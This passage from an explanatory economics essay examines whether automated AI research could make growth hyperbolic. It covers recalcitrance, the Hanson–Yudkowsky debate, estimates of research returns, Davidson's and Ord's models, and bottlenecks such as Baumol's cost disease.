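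The next table gives the result for several cases, where I is the system's intelligence. When the system does the work, its effort is proportional to I.

| Who does the work | Recalcitrance | Growth of I |
|---|---|---|
| A constant number of people | Constant | Linear |
| A constant number of people | Falls in proportion to 1/I | Exponential |
| The system | Rises in proportion to I | Linear |
| The system | Constant | Exponential |
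| The system | Falls in proportion to 1/I | Hyperbolic, with B = 1 |

If a constant team of people has been improving a system exponentially, recalcitrance must have been falling. If the system then takes over the work and recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way, growth becomes hyperbolic, as in the example of the chip designers. In the ideas production function with λ = 1, recalcitrance is A^(β−1), so it falls if β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1. The estimates of β imply that recalcitrance falls for chips (0.2) and rises for the whole US economy (3.1).

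Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low when AI reaches human level. Progress might have been held up by one missing insight, and finding it could take the AI from well below human ability to well above it. People may also underestimate progress, because they think of a dull person and a genius as far apart when the two are close together on a wider scale of intelligence.

He also considers software copies of scanned human brains. Making the first copy might require great advances in scanning, but people could then improve it by changing its software, which may be easier. Recalcitrance could rise again once they had made the easiest changes. So even if growth became hyperbolic, it might remain so only for a limited time.

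These situations are hypothetical. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of the chapter, one reader found the case for a fast transition weak. The reader thought AI developers had probably already used up any surplus of computing power and data, and that using such a surplus would bring only a one-time gain anyway. A fast transition would then depend on an enormous increase in optimisation power.

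Another difficulty is that the equation has no unit of intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power produces only a linear rise in a chess program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. The same program can therefore improve exponentially by one measure and linearly by another, so its recalcitrance depends on the measure used. Bostrom accepts that the equation is only qualitative until someone defines its terms. Recent models often measure AI by how efficiently it uses computing power. This makes the equation usable, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that such models describe an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

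Bostrom's often-quoted figure for economic growth, a doubling time of about two weeks, comes from Hanson's growth modes, not from this equation. Bostrom writes that people who expect another change of growth mode because of the historical pattern may find it hard to imagine without minds much faster and more efficient than human ones. He does "not place much weight" on the pattern, and he says that his case for taking machine superintelligence seriously does not depend on it. Even if such growth required superintelligent machines, those machines might not produce it.

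### One system or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the prospect of an intelligence explosion online in 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson's main objection was that innovation comes from the whole economy. Thousands of firms and researchers improve computing, and they sell or copy each other's ideas. Even an AI as capable as a person, he argued, would contribute only a small part of this progress. It would usually gain more by selling an innovation to many others than by keeping it secret, so the whole economy would speed up and no single system would get far ahead.

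Yudkowsky agrees that rich countries do not keep pulling further ahead, because poorer ones can import their knowledge. When he wrote, China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by about 3%. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because the two species did not exchange genes. He expects AI projects to be more like separate species, since they may keep their methods secret and their systems may be too different to share improvements.

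Yudkowsky adds that large enough returns would make a small lead decisive. If a project were seven days ahead and its AI improved enormously within those days, its rivals could not catch up. This reply assumes the large returns that are in dispute, so it gives no independent reason to expect one system to win. He also concedes that chess programs improved faster after programmers began to share their code, which made him take Hanson's scenario more seriously.

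They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson preferred to extrapolate from earlier economic transitions, because theories about unfamiliar events are easy to invent and hard to check. Yudkowsky replied that the answer depends on which comparison one chooses. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compared the arrival of superintelligent AI to Moore's law, Hanson to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and an online commenter to failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky's criticism is fair, especially since Hanson had so few transitions to extrapolate from. But Yudkowsky's alternative depends on quantities that nobody had measured, and he claimed only that it gave the direction of the change.

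The dispute matters less for economic growth than for who would control the technology. In Hanson's scenario, people can copy software versions of human brains as easily as they can buy computers, and the world economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Even doubling once a year means 100% annual growth, more than three times the threshold for explosive growth. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson considered only an increase in the number of minds, when faster or better-designed minds would have a larger effect. Hanson replied that leaving these factors out of a model did not mean he thought they were negligible.

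### AI, technology and output

Good, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson make different predictions, though they are often cited for the same one. Their predictions are that AI systems could improve faster, that technology in general could, and that output could grow faster.

Good argues that AI would improve faster. His remark about the last invention also suggests that machines would take over the rest of technology, but his argument is not about output growth.

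Yudkowsky also argues mainly that AI will improve faster, and he expects new technology to follow. In his example, an AI works out how proteins fold and uses the knowledge to build microscopic factories. A specialised AI program, AlphaFold, has since largely solved protein structure prediction, but no such factories have appeared. He distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a general economic or technological speedup, and when he announced the paper he asked economists to model the growth of intelligence rather than "non-cognitive 'technological acceleration'". He thought that without changes to minds, the century after 2000 might see roughly as much technological change as the century before. His argument therefore does not depend on Kremer's loop between population and ideas.

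Bostrom likewise argues for a rapid rise in machine intelligence and mentions faster economic growth only as an illustration. Hanson makes the strongest claim about output, although he rejects Yudkowsky's version of the intelligence explosion.

AI could improve faster without speeding up technology much in other fields. An AI that is excellent at improving AI software might do little for medicine if clinical trials still take as long. New technology may not raise output quickly, because firms first have to build the equipment that uses it. Output can also grow without any new technology if machines can do all the work and people keep building more of them.

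The decoupling claim depends most on whether AI can do research outside its own field. If AI improved only itself, most industries would still need human researchers for new ideas, and under the semi-endogenous formula their progress would still depend on population growth. If AI could do research in every field, research effort everywhere could keep growing as AI improved, even with a constant population.

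## When automated research makes growth explosive

Economists who model automated AI research usually measure its progress by software efficiency, or how much useful work AI systems do with a given amount of computing power. If a new version of an AI researcher needs half as much computing power as the old one, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Successful research then increases the number of researchers, as in Kremer's model.

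### Software that improves itself

Let S be software efficiency. The ideas production function for software is

dS/dt = E^λ S^(1−β)

Suppose machines do all the research and run on an amount of computing power C. Their research effort is then E = CS, and substituting this gives

dS/dt = C^λ S^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−β), so the exponent B is λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic only if λ exceeds β.

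Each doubling of S doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, but it also makes the next percentage improvement 2^β times as hard to find. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller, even though machines do all the work.

Kremer's condition, λ/(1−a) > β, becomes the software condition when land's share, 1−a, is 1. The software condition is stricter when land's share is less than 1. With a land share of one third, a 1% improvement in technology supported 3% more people, but a 1% improvement in software efficiency provides only 1% more AI researchers.

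Authors use r for different quantities. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines r as 1 + λ − β, which equals 1 + B. Li and colleagues define it as λ/β, the return to research. Growth is hyperbolic when either version is above 1, but only Ord's version determines how quickly growth accelerates.

Two published sets of values illustrate the difference. Li and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues (2026), in the working paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give a ratio of 1.39 and a B of 0.39. The default values in *GATE* are λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, which give a similar ratio of 1.25 but a B of only 0.08. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, the singularity is 19 months away with their values and almost seven years away with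 those from *GATE*.

Chan and colleagues calculated that the first nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, would take about 17 months, but they did not expect progress to become infinite two months later.

Their λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times as many ideas, whereas most economists assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. With the same ratio and λ = 1, the singularity would be about 26 months away instead of 19.

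### Estimates for software

Most estimates of λ/β use the semi-endogenous formula, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes measuring the growth of research effort as a spending-weighted average of the growth rates of human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that do research.

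The result is sensitive to small errors in these rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. Suppose software efficiency tripled every year and research effort grew as fast as staff. Then λ/β would be 1.6 if staff numbers doubled every year and exactly 1 if they tripled. Researchers also lack detailed company figures for the two kinds of computing power, which could have grown at quite different rates.

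In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) looked at older fields of software where progress is easier to measure. Their figure for chess comes from Stockfish, a leading chess program. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best way to use limited resources.

| Field | λ/β |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.825 |
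| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of practice needed) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Only the SAT solver interval lies entirely above 1, and chess, the field with the best data, has an estimate below 1. With λ = 1, the chess estimate implies that each doubling of efficiency would take 16% longer than the last, even with fully automated research.

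The chess data also don't settle whether effort caused the progress. The link between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but people may also have put more work into Stockfish when it was improving quickly. Erdil and colleagues had no way to correct for this. They also warn that simply dividing the growth rates would have overestimated the return for chess, probably by a lot.

Later estimates are mostly above 1. *GATE* takes 1.25 as typical of the results in *Estimating Idea Production*. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 1.2 to 1.8 for recent AI software. Chan and colleagues quote one estimate with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which does not exclude a return below 1.

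These figures share the same weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), argue that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise. Counts of published papers miss ideas that come from other fields, and figures for staff and computing power at AI companies omit research done elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments that deliberately vary the amount of research effort, which could separate its effect on progress from the effect of progress on effort.

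Estimating λ and β separately, for example as 1.40 and 1.01, requires further assumptions, so estimates of when a singularity would come are even less certain than estimates of whether one would come at all.

The ratio may also be the wrong number to compare with 1, because the historical growth in research effort included more computing power for experiments, which the equation for S holds constant. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a simulation by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, treats the two inputs separately. Cognitive labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, while computing power for experiments stays fixed. If each contributed half of research effort in a Cobb-Douglas function, λ/β would have to exceed 2 for software growth to become hyperbolic. Few of the estimates are that high, although the upper ends of several ranges are. A return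 above 1 is therefore plausible but would not by itself make software growth hyperbolic.

### Feedback through the rest of the economy

Better AI can help to design chips, develop other technologies and produce goods, as well as improve software. Davidson and colleagues combine these effects in a semi-endogenous growth model. They call growth "explosive" when it is super-exponential, whether or not it exceeds 30% a year.

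The model has four sectors, and f is the share of tasks in each that machines can do: f_Y in final output, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in all other research. Each research sector has its own β, with λ set to 1. As before, 1−α is labour's share of income. Growth is hyperbolic if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

A simplified economy shows where each term comes from. In it, AI labour depends on software efficiency, hardware efficiency (computing power per dollar of chips), and spending on chips, which rises with output. Suppose AI labour increases by 1% while the number of people stays the same.

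- Research effort in software rises by f_S%, because machines do only that share of the tasks. This eventually raises software efficiency by f_S/β_S%.
- Hardware efficiency rises by f_H/β_H% in the same way.
- Other technology rises by f_A/β_A%. People reinvest some of the extra output in capital, so output rises by f_A/((1−α)β_A)%.
- Machines also do f_Y of the work in production, which adds f_Y% to output.

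All four effects increase AI labour again, and their sum is the size of the second increase. The process fades if the sum is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1, as with k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction.

Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. With a labour share of two thirds, the condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.48f_A > 1

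Hardware has by far the largest weight because its β is so low. The next table gives the share of tasks that machines would have to do, first with this low β for hardware and then with higher values.

| Where machines do the tasks | β_H = 0.2 | β_H = 0.4 | β_H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 13% | 20% | 29% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 29% | 50% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 40% | 100% |

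Automating software research alone would only just reach the threshold, and only if all of it were automated. Automating general research alone would never reach it, because ideas outside computing get harder to find too quickly.

The low β for hardware comes from Bloom and colleagues' figures for Moore's law. It is one of the best-measured values in the literature, but it describes transistor counts during an unusually successful half-century. The relevant quantity in the model is computing power per dollar, which also depends on the cost of chip factories. β could also rise as engineers approach the physical limits on shrinking transistors. If β reached 1, the thresholds would more than double.

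The condition also determines whether automation can free growth from population growth. Below the threshold, growth in output per person still fades if the population is constant, but automation makes population growth much more effective at sustaining it. In the simplified economy without automation, a population growing by 1% a year eventually sustains growth of 0.5% a year in output per person. If machines do 10% of the tasks in every sector, the figure is 4.3%. Above the threshold, growth accelerates even with a constant population. As long as the automated shares stay fixed, growth with a constant population therefore either fades or accelerates, except exactly at the threshold.

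### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress, assuming that machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years.

Software contributes exactly 1 to the sum, which is enough to reach the threshold by itself. The other sectors add about 0.3, of which hardware provides 0.25. The result therefore depends on the software estimate. If λ/β for software were below about 0.68, the total would be less than 1 and there would be no singularity. The chess estimate is high enough, but the ranges for reinforcement learning and linear programming extend well below 0.68.

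A more serious problem is how far software would have to improve. When machines do 5% of the tasks in hardware research, research effort grows as AI labour to the power of 0.05. A tenfold increase in AI labour raises effort by only 12%, and doubling effort takes about a millionfold increase. Most of that increase would have to come from better software, since the extra effort is supposed to produce the better hardware. Nobody knows whether software efficiency can rise that much with β unchanged. Li and colleagues note that Chan and colleagues expect physical limits to push λ/β below 1 eventually.

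Output would respond slowly as well. In the simplified economy, a millionfold increase in AI labour raises output less than threefold, even after technology and capital have fully adjusted. Software could therefore improve enormously for years before economic growth became explosive, meaning more than 30% a year. The singularity date is a poor guide to when people would notice living standards growing much faster.

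The simulation also starts with software research fully automated, so its six years do not include the time needed to get there. The assumption that machines can do 5% of the tasks in chip design is more cautious. Machines that could do all software research could probably do more than that, and a larger share would strengthen the feedback considerably. In an extension with bottlenecks, Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if tasks are automated fast enough.

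### Acceleration without a singularity

All these models raise technology to a fixed power. With that type of equation, super-exponential growth always has a finite-time singularity, but Ord shows that this is a result of the chosen equation. He starts from a more general one, dA/dt = f(A), where A is the capability of AI and f can be any positive function. The time needed to raise A by a small amount dA is dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

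t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

with the integral running from the current level of A to infinity. A singularity occurs only if this integral is finite. For A^1.001 it is. For the equation

dA/dt = A log A

the integral is infinite, although growth eventually exceeds every exponential. The logarithm of A itself grows exponentially, so A might rise from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million in equal periods. Such growth could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another.

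Ord accepts that this is a narrow case, since even slightly faster growth in the difficulty of ideas would end it. His stronger objection is that the equations treat improvement as continuous, so every gain immediately speeds up the next one. But AI developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

If every round takes equally long, no singularity is possible, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. For example, if B = 1 and growth starts at 10% per round, A becomes infinite after 10 rounds in the continuous form of the equation. If the gains arrive only at the end of each round, A has risen sixfold after 10 rounds, 400-fold after 14 and 26-million-fold after 16.

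A singularity therefore requires ever shorter rounds. Ord proves that one occurs if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the improvements add up to infinity. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If round n takes 1/n years, the rounds still get shorter, but their total length is infinite, so there is no singularity however large the improvements are.

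The size of each improvement matters much less. If the rounds shorten quickly enough, growth is explosive even when each one adds the same amount to A. A power-law equation obscures this because it combines the size and frequency of improvements into a single growth rate.

Generation times are unlikely to fall to zero. Ord says it takes decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips. Improving the main training process takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but that software is such a small part of the system that the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same.

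This weakens the case for using the automation thresholds as a guide to timing. Hardware research contributes most to the sum in the model of Davidson and colleagues, and it also has some of the longest rounds, so an economy could be well above the threshold and still take a long time to accelerate.

Ord finds it more plausible that growth passes through phases than that it reaches a singularity. Growth would be exponential while people do the research, then accelerate as automation shortens each round. Once the rounds cannot be shortened further, growth would be exponential again, but much faster, and would finally level off near some limit. During the fast exponential phase, B would be 0 and progress in AI would not depend on the number of human researchers. So the basic decoupling claim could hold for AI research even if the stronger claim, that growth keeps accelerating, is false.

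Change could still be very rapid. Ord points out that merely speeding up current research tenfold would produce a decade of progress every year. His argument also does not establish how far growth would accelerate before the generation time stopped falling. This matters more for the economy than whether an idealised curve reaches infinity.

### A delay before deployment

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a delay, D, to the equation for software:

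dS/dt = c S(t)^(1−β) (kS(t−D))^λ

Here c and k are constants. The difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the best software today, S(t), but the AI systems doing the research use the software from D months ago. During the next D months, all the AI labour comes from software that already exists, so S can rise only by a finite amount. The same applies to every later period of D months.

If λ/β is above 1, the logarithm of S eventually grows by a factor of λ/β in every period of length D. With the values of Chan and colleagues and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had become a thousand times as efficient as it was at the start would be a million times as efficient about 6.4 months later, and a trillion times as efficient after another 6.4 months.

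The proof requires all feedback to be subject to the delay. If some improvements took effect at once, the result might not hold. But those improvements would still have to be powerful enough to sustain hyperbolic growth, and the fastest ones seem to be the most limited.

Research can also slow down because AI labour goes elsewhere. If developers move a constant share of it to safety work or commercial use, this delays the singularity in the version without a delay but does not prevent it. Li and colleagues calculate that growth becomes exponential if this share rises with capability. With the same λ and β, the share would have to reach 47% when software is ten times as capable as today and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable.

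### How soon acceleration would be visible

Even if growth were heading for a singularity, it might be hard to recognise in time. Li and colleagues study a version of the model without a delay, in which improvements arrive at random but more often as software gets better. They ask how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish this process from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. Every row of the table uses B = 0.39 and the same average growth rate at the start.

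| Size of each improvement | Average time to singularity | 90% range | Improvements needed to detect it | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 0.3 months |

If research advances through many small improvements, the date when growth becomes explosive is predictable, and the acceleration is visible early. If it advances through a few large ones, the date is very uncertain, and evidence of the acceleration appears shortly before it. Li and colleagues do not know which case real AI research most resembles, because no data define the size of an "idea".

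The test is also far easier than the real task, because the observer knows the initial rate of progress and how much each improvement would speed up the next, and sees every improvement as it happens. Actual observers see papers, experiments and new models, and have to judge which of them matter. If the observer didn't know the size of the speed-up and it could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations would be enough.

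Uncertainty about λ/β makes the date even harder to predict. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a probability distribution that matches the interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Under this distribution, the ratio has a 74% chance of being above 1. If it is, the median time to the singularity is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. These probabilities depend on the chosen distribution and on a model without delays or physical limits, so they show how widely the dates could vary rather than how likely a singularity is.

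All of these calculations assume that the type of equation is known. Ord shows that without this assumption, no measurement over a limited period can establish whether growth is heading for a singularity, because the answer depends on how the process behaves at levels nobody has yet observed. If an AI system improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, this might suggest hyperbolic growth, but if the monthly rate simply kept rising by 10 percentage points, growth would be super-exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord therefore suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would show directly whether the rounds of improvement were getting shorter.

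## Bottlenecks that could hold growth down

Better AI software raises world output only as far as the rest of the economy can use it. A drug company with unlimited promising molecules still has to test them on patients, and a builder with perfect plans still needs electricians. Tasks like these are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so the scarcest task limits output.

### When one task becomes unlimited

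Suppose that output, Y, depends on two tasks, design (D) and construction (C). Design accounts for 20% of spending and construction for 80%, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If both tasks and output start at 1, then

1/Y = 0.2/D + 0.8/C

If AI makes design ten times as plentiful while construction stays the same, 1/Y falls to 0.82 and output rises by 22%. If design becomes unlimited, the first term disappears and output rises by 25%, so all progress in design after the first tenfold increase adds less than 3%.

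The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula. If tasks with a share s of spending become unlimited and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

where ε is the elasticity of substitution. They apply it to software, which is about 2% of US output, and to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, which they put at one third.

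| Tasks that become unlimited | Gain in output if ε = 0.3 | If ε = 0.5 | If ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The gains are small partly because the formula holds everything else fixed. Suppose cognitive work, other human work and capital each receive a third of income, and ε is 0.3. If the displaced office workers take up the remaining human tasks, output rises by 48% instead of 19%. Once people have also invested enough to restore the old ratio of capital to output, output reaches 2.7 times its original level, which is still a finite, one-time gain.

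### Baumol's cost disease

In the design and construction example, a tenfold improvement in design cuts its share of spending from 20% to 2.4%, because its price falls by more than its quantity rises. The economist William Baumol described this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, for whole industries in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as long to play as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Spending therefore shifts from industries with fast productivity growth to those with slow growth.

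Growth slows as spending shifts toward the tasks that improve slowly, because the growth rate of total output is an average of the tasks' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. If design improves by 10% a year and construction by 1%, and design starts with 20% of spending, output grows by 2.8% a year at first, 1.4% after 20 years and barely more than 1% after 50.

Computers seem to have followed this pattern. Their share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power kept multiplying. Jones and Tonetti take the fall as evidence that the elasticity is below 1. The earlier rise also fits an elasticity below 1 if firms were using computers for many new tasks at the time.

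Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that the long-run US growth rate has stayed near 2% a year, although people now have about 100 million times as much computing power on their desks as in the 1970s. Perhaps the economy needed all the innovations of the past 150 years just to maintain that rate. The steady growth rate is good evidence that making one input very cheap need not accelerate growth. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly every job, because people still had to do most tasks after computers became cheap.

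### Weak links in past and future growth

Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks "weak links". To find out how automation has affected growth, they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, they took over 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

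When machines take over a task, the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, this alone would raise the effective amount of labour by 2.4% a year, slightly more than the 2.3% rise in the official data. So either people hardly improved at each task, or other losses cancelled the improvement. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

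Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines in the same tasks would have added little, because the tasks left to people would have held output back.

This result is sensitive to ChatGPT's estimate of how fast machines took over tasks. If they had done so at half that rate, their advantage over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In a January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti attributed essentially all productivity growth to automation, and warned that their use of ChatGPT was the "weak link" in the results. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, puts automation's contribution to growth at around half.

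Jones and Tonetti also assume the elasticity of 0.3 rather than estimate it from the history of automation. They base it on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, with results between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these results as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites a higher range for capital and labour, from 0.45 to 0.87.

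For the future, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which machines take over tasks in research as well as in production, so automation leads to more ideas and then to more automation. They run it under two assumptions:

- If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. The January version gave 19%.
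- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people always have to do some of the tasks.

The second projection starts at about twice the recent growth rate, so it describes a break with the past. In the first projection, whether machines can do the last few tasks makes no visible difference to growth for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything, but if people always have to do 3% of the tasks, it eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Steady growth over the next few decades would therefore be consistent with either outcome.

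In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links could make AI dangerous sooner, because someone could do great harm by using AI to damage one essential part of the economy, such as the financial system.

### Research tasks that AI cannot do

Benjamin Jones (2025) applied the same reasoning to laboratories in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, a research team divides a fixed budget between machines and people to make progress as fast as possible. The result depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the tasks complement one another.

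Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI can do half of the tasks, at first for the same cost as people. If AI becomes a hundred times as cost-effective, research speeds up 3.3-fold. Even infinitely good AI would speed it up only fourfold. If AI could do three quarters of the tasks, the limit would be 16-fold. Extending AI to more tasks therefore matters much more than making it better at the tasks it already does.

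In the model, a small improvement in AI speeds up research by the percentage improvement multiplied by the machines' share of the research budget. In the example, this share starts at 50%, so AI that is 10% better speeds up research by about 5%. Once AI is a hundred times as cost-effective, the share has fallen to 9% and the same improvement adds less than 1%, an example of Baumol's cost disease.

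Cancer research illustrates which tasks might remain. AI can already help determine a protein's structure, but researchers must also test new compounds in cells, animals and people. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect that experiments and clinical trials could hold back scientific productivity for a long time.

Agrawal and his co-authors, however, divide research into finding questions, finding ideas, designing tests and carrying them out, and multiply the productivity of the four stages together. Their equation has no strict bottleneck, because a tenfold improvement in design makes research ten times as productive even if testing never improves. Some fields are probably closer to this case and others to Benjamin Jones's. A mathematician can check many ideas without a laboratory, but a drug trial must last long enough for the disease to respond.

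### Acemoglu's low estimate

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55% and national output by at most 0.90% over the next ten years, as Agrawal and colleagues report. Spread over the decade, the productivity gain would add less than 0.06 percentage points a year to growth in productivity.

Such small figures are plausible if AI saves a moderate amount on a limited set of tasks. For example, a saving of 15% on tasks that make up 4% of costs raises productivity by 0.6%. The result is only as reliable as the estimates of how many tasks AI can profitably do and how much it saves on each. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and calculated an increase of 0.7 percentage points a year, which is more than ten times his figure but still far below what explosive growth would require.

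Another objection is that Acemoglu leaves out AI's effect on science, because he thought large scientific advances from AI unlikely within ten years. Agrawal and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether his low estimate is right, but they point out that even modest changes in how people produce knowledge could raise long-run growth. They note that the heads of leading AI companies expect far more than Acemoglu does, but also that optimism helps these companies raise money. His estimate is a useful check on claims about the next few years, but it has little bearing on the decoupling claim, which concerns AI that can do most work, including research.

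### Regulation, resources and preferences

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, discusses what might prevent growth above 30% a year even if AI could do most human work.

| Obstacle | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely |
| Shortages of land, energy or capital | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | Unlikely |
| Research being harder than expected | Very unlikely |
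| Preference for human work | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu expect regulation to restrain AI about as imperfectly as it has restrained nuclear weapons, because a country that held back would give up income and military strength. They also cite England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery but failed to stop its industrial technology from spreading between the 1780s and 1840s. Governments can more easily enforce rules about how a technology is used at home than stop it from crossing borders. They could, for example, require doctors to supervise AI in hospitals. Such rules would keep people in certain tasks, and their effect on growth would depend on how many tasks they covered.

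Land and energy supplies leave room for much more growth. People use about a thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, and only 1.5% of habitable land is built up. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could rise about a hundredfold even if the economy did not use either more efficiently. At 30% growth a year, a hundredfold rise would take just under 18 years.

These limits apply to the size of the economy, but its growth rate depends on how fast people can build power stations and factories. The review gives the example of China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a peak of around 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help double that peak.

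They also calculate that growth would accelerate as long as the exponents of inputs that people cannot accumulate add up to less than 0.32. Energy and land are well below this today, but the comparison assumes their importance stays the same. If they are hard to replace, their share of spending would rise as everything else became plentiful.

The review does not discuss physical experiments separately. The closest objection it covers is that research may be harder than expected, which Erdil and Besiroglu dismiss because a growing number of AI workers could produce explosive growth without any new technology. They calculate that if people save 20% of output, this requires an AI that can replace an average US worker to cost no more than about $15,000. Their estimate of the actual cost, based on the computing power of the human brain, was also about $15,000, which leaves very little margin,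 and it did not include robots. Later work, including Benjamin Jones's model and Ord's argument that each round of improvement takes time, makes experiments look more important for the speed of research.

Slow automation could prevent explosive growth by spreading the gains over more years. A 10,000-fold rise in output means growth of 12% a year if it takes 80 years, and 30% if it takes 35. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition could plausibly take 30 to 40 years at most, so their slowest case is close to the threshold for explosive growth.

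Their estimate mainly concerns how soon AI could do the work, but firms may then take decades to adopt it. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Electric lighting and personal computers each took 30 years to reach half of households.

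People may also want other people to do certain jobs, even if machines do them equally well. Viewers still watch human chess players, although computers play better. If people have to do a share f of all tasks and machines make the rest unlimited, output can rise by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−ε))

provided that all workers move to the remaining tasks. In the most pessimistic case that Erdil and Besiroglu consider, f is 25% and ε is one third, and output rises eightfold. That would sustain growth of 30% a year for about eight years. The lower elasticity that Jones and Tonetti use hardly changes this, since output would still rise sevenfold.

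A preference for human work therefore gives little reason to rule out a burst of explosive growth, but much more to doubt that the growth would last, because output would approach a ceiling that rises only as fast as people improve at the tasks they still do.

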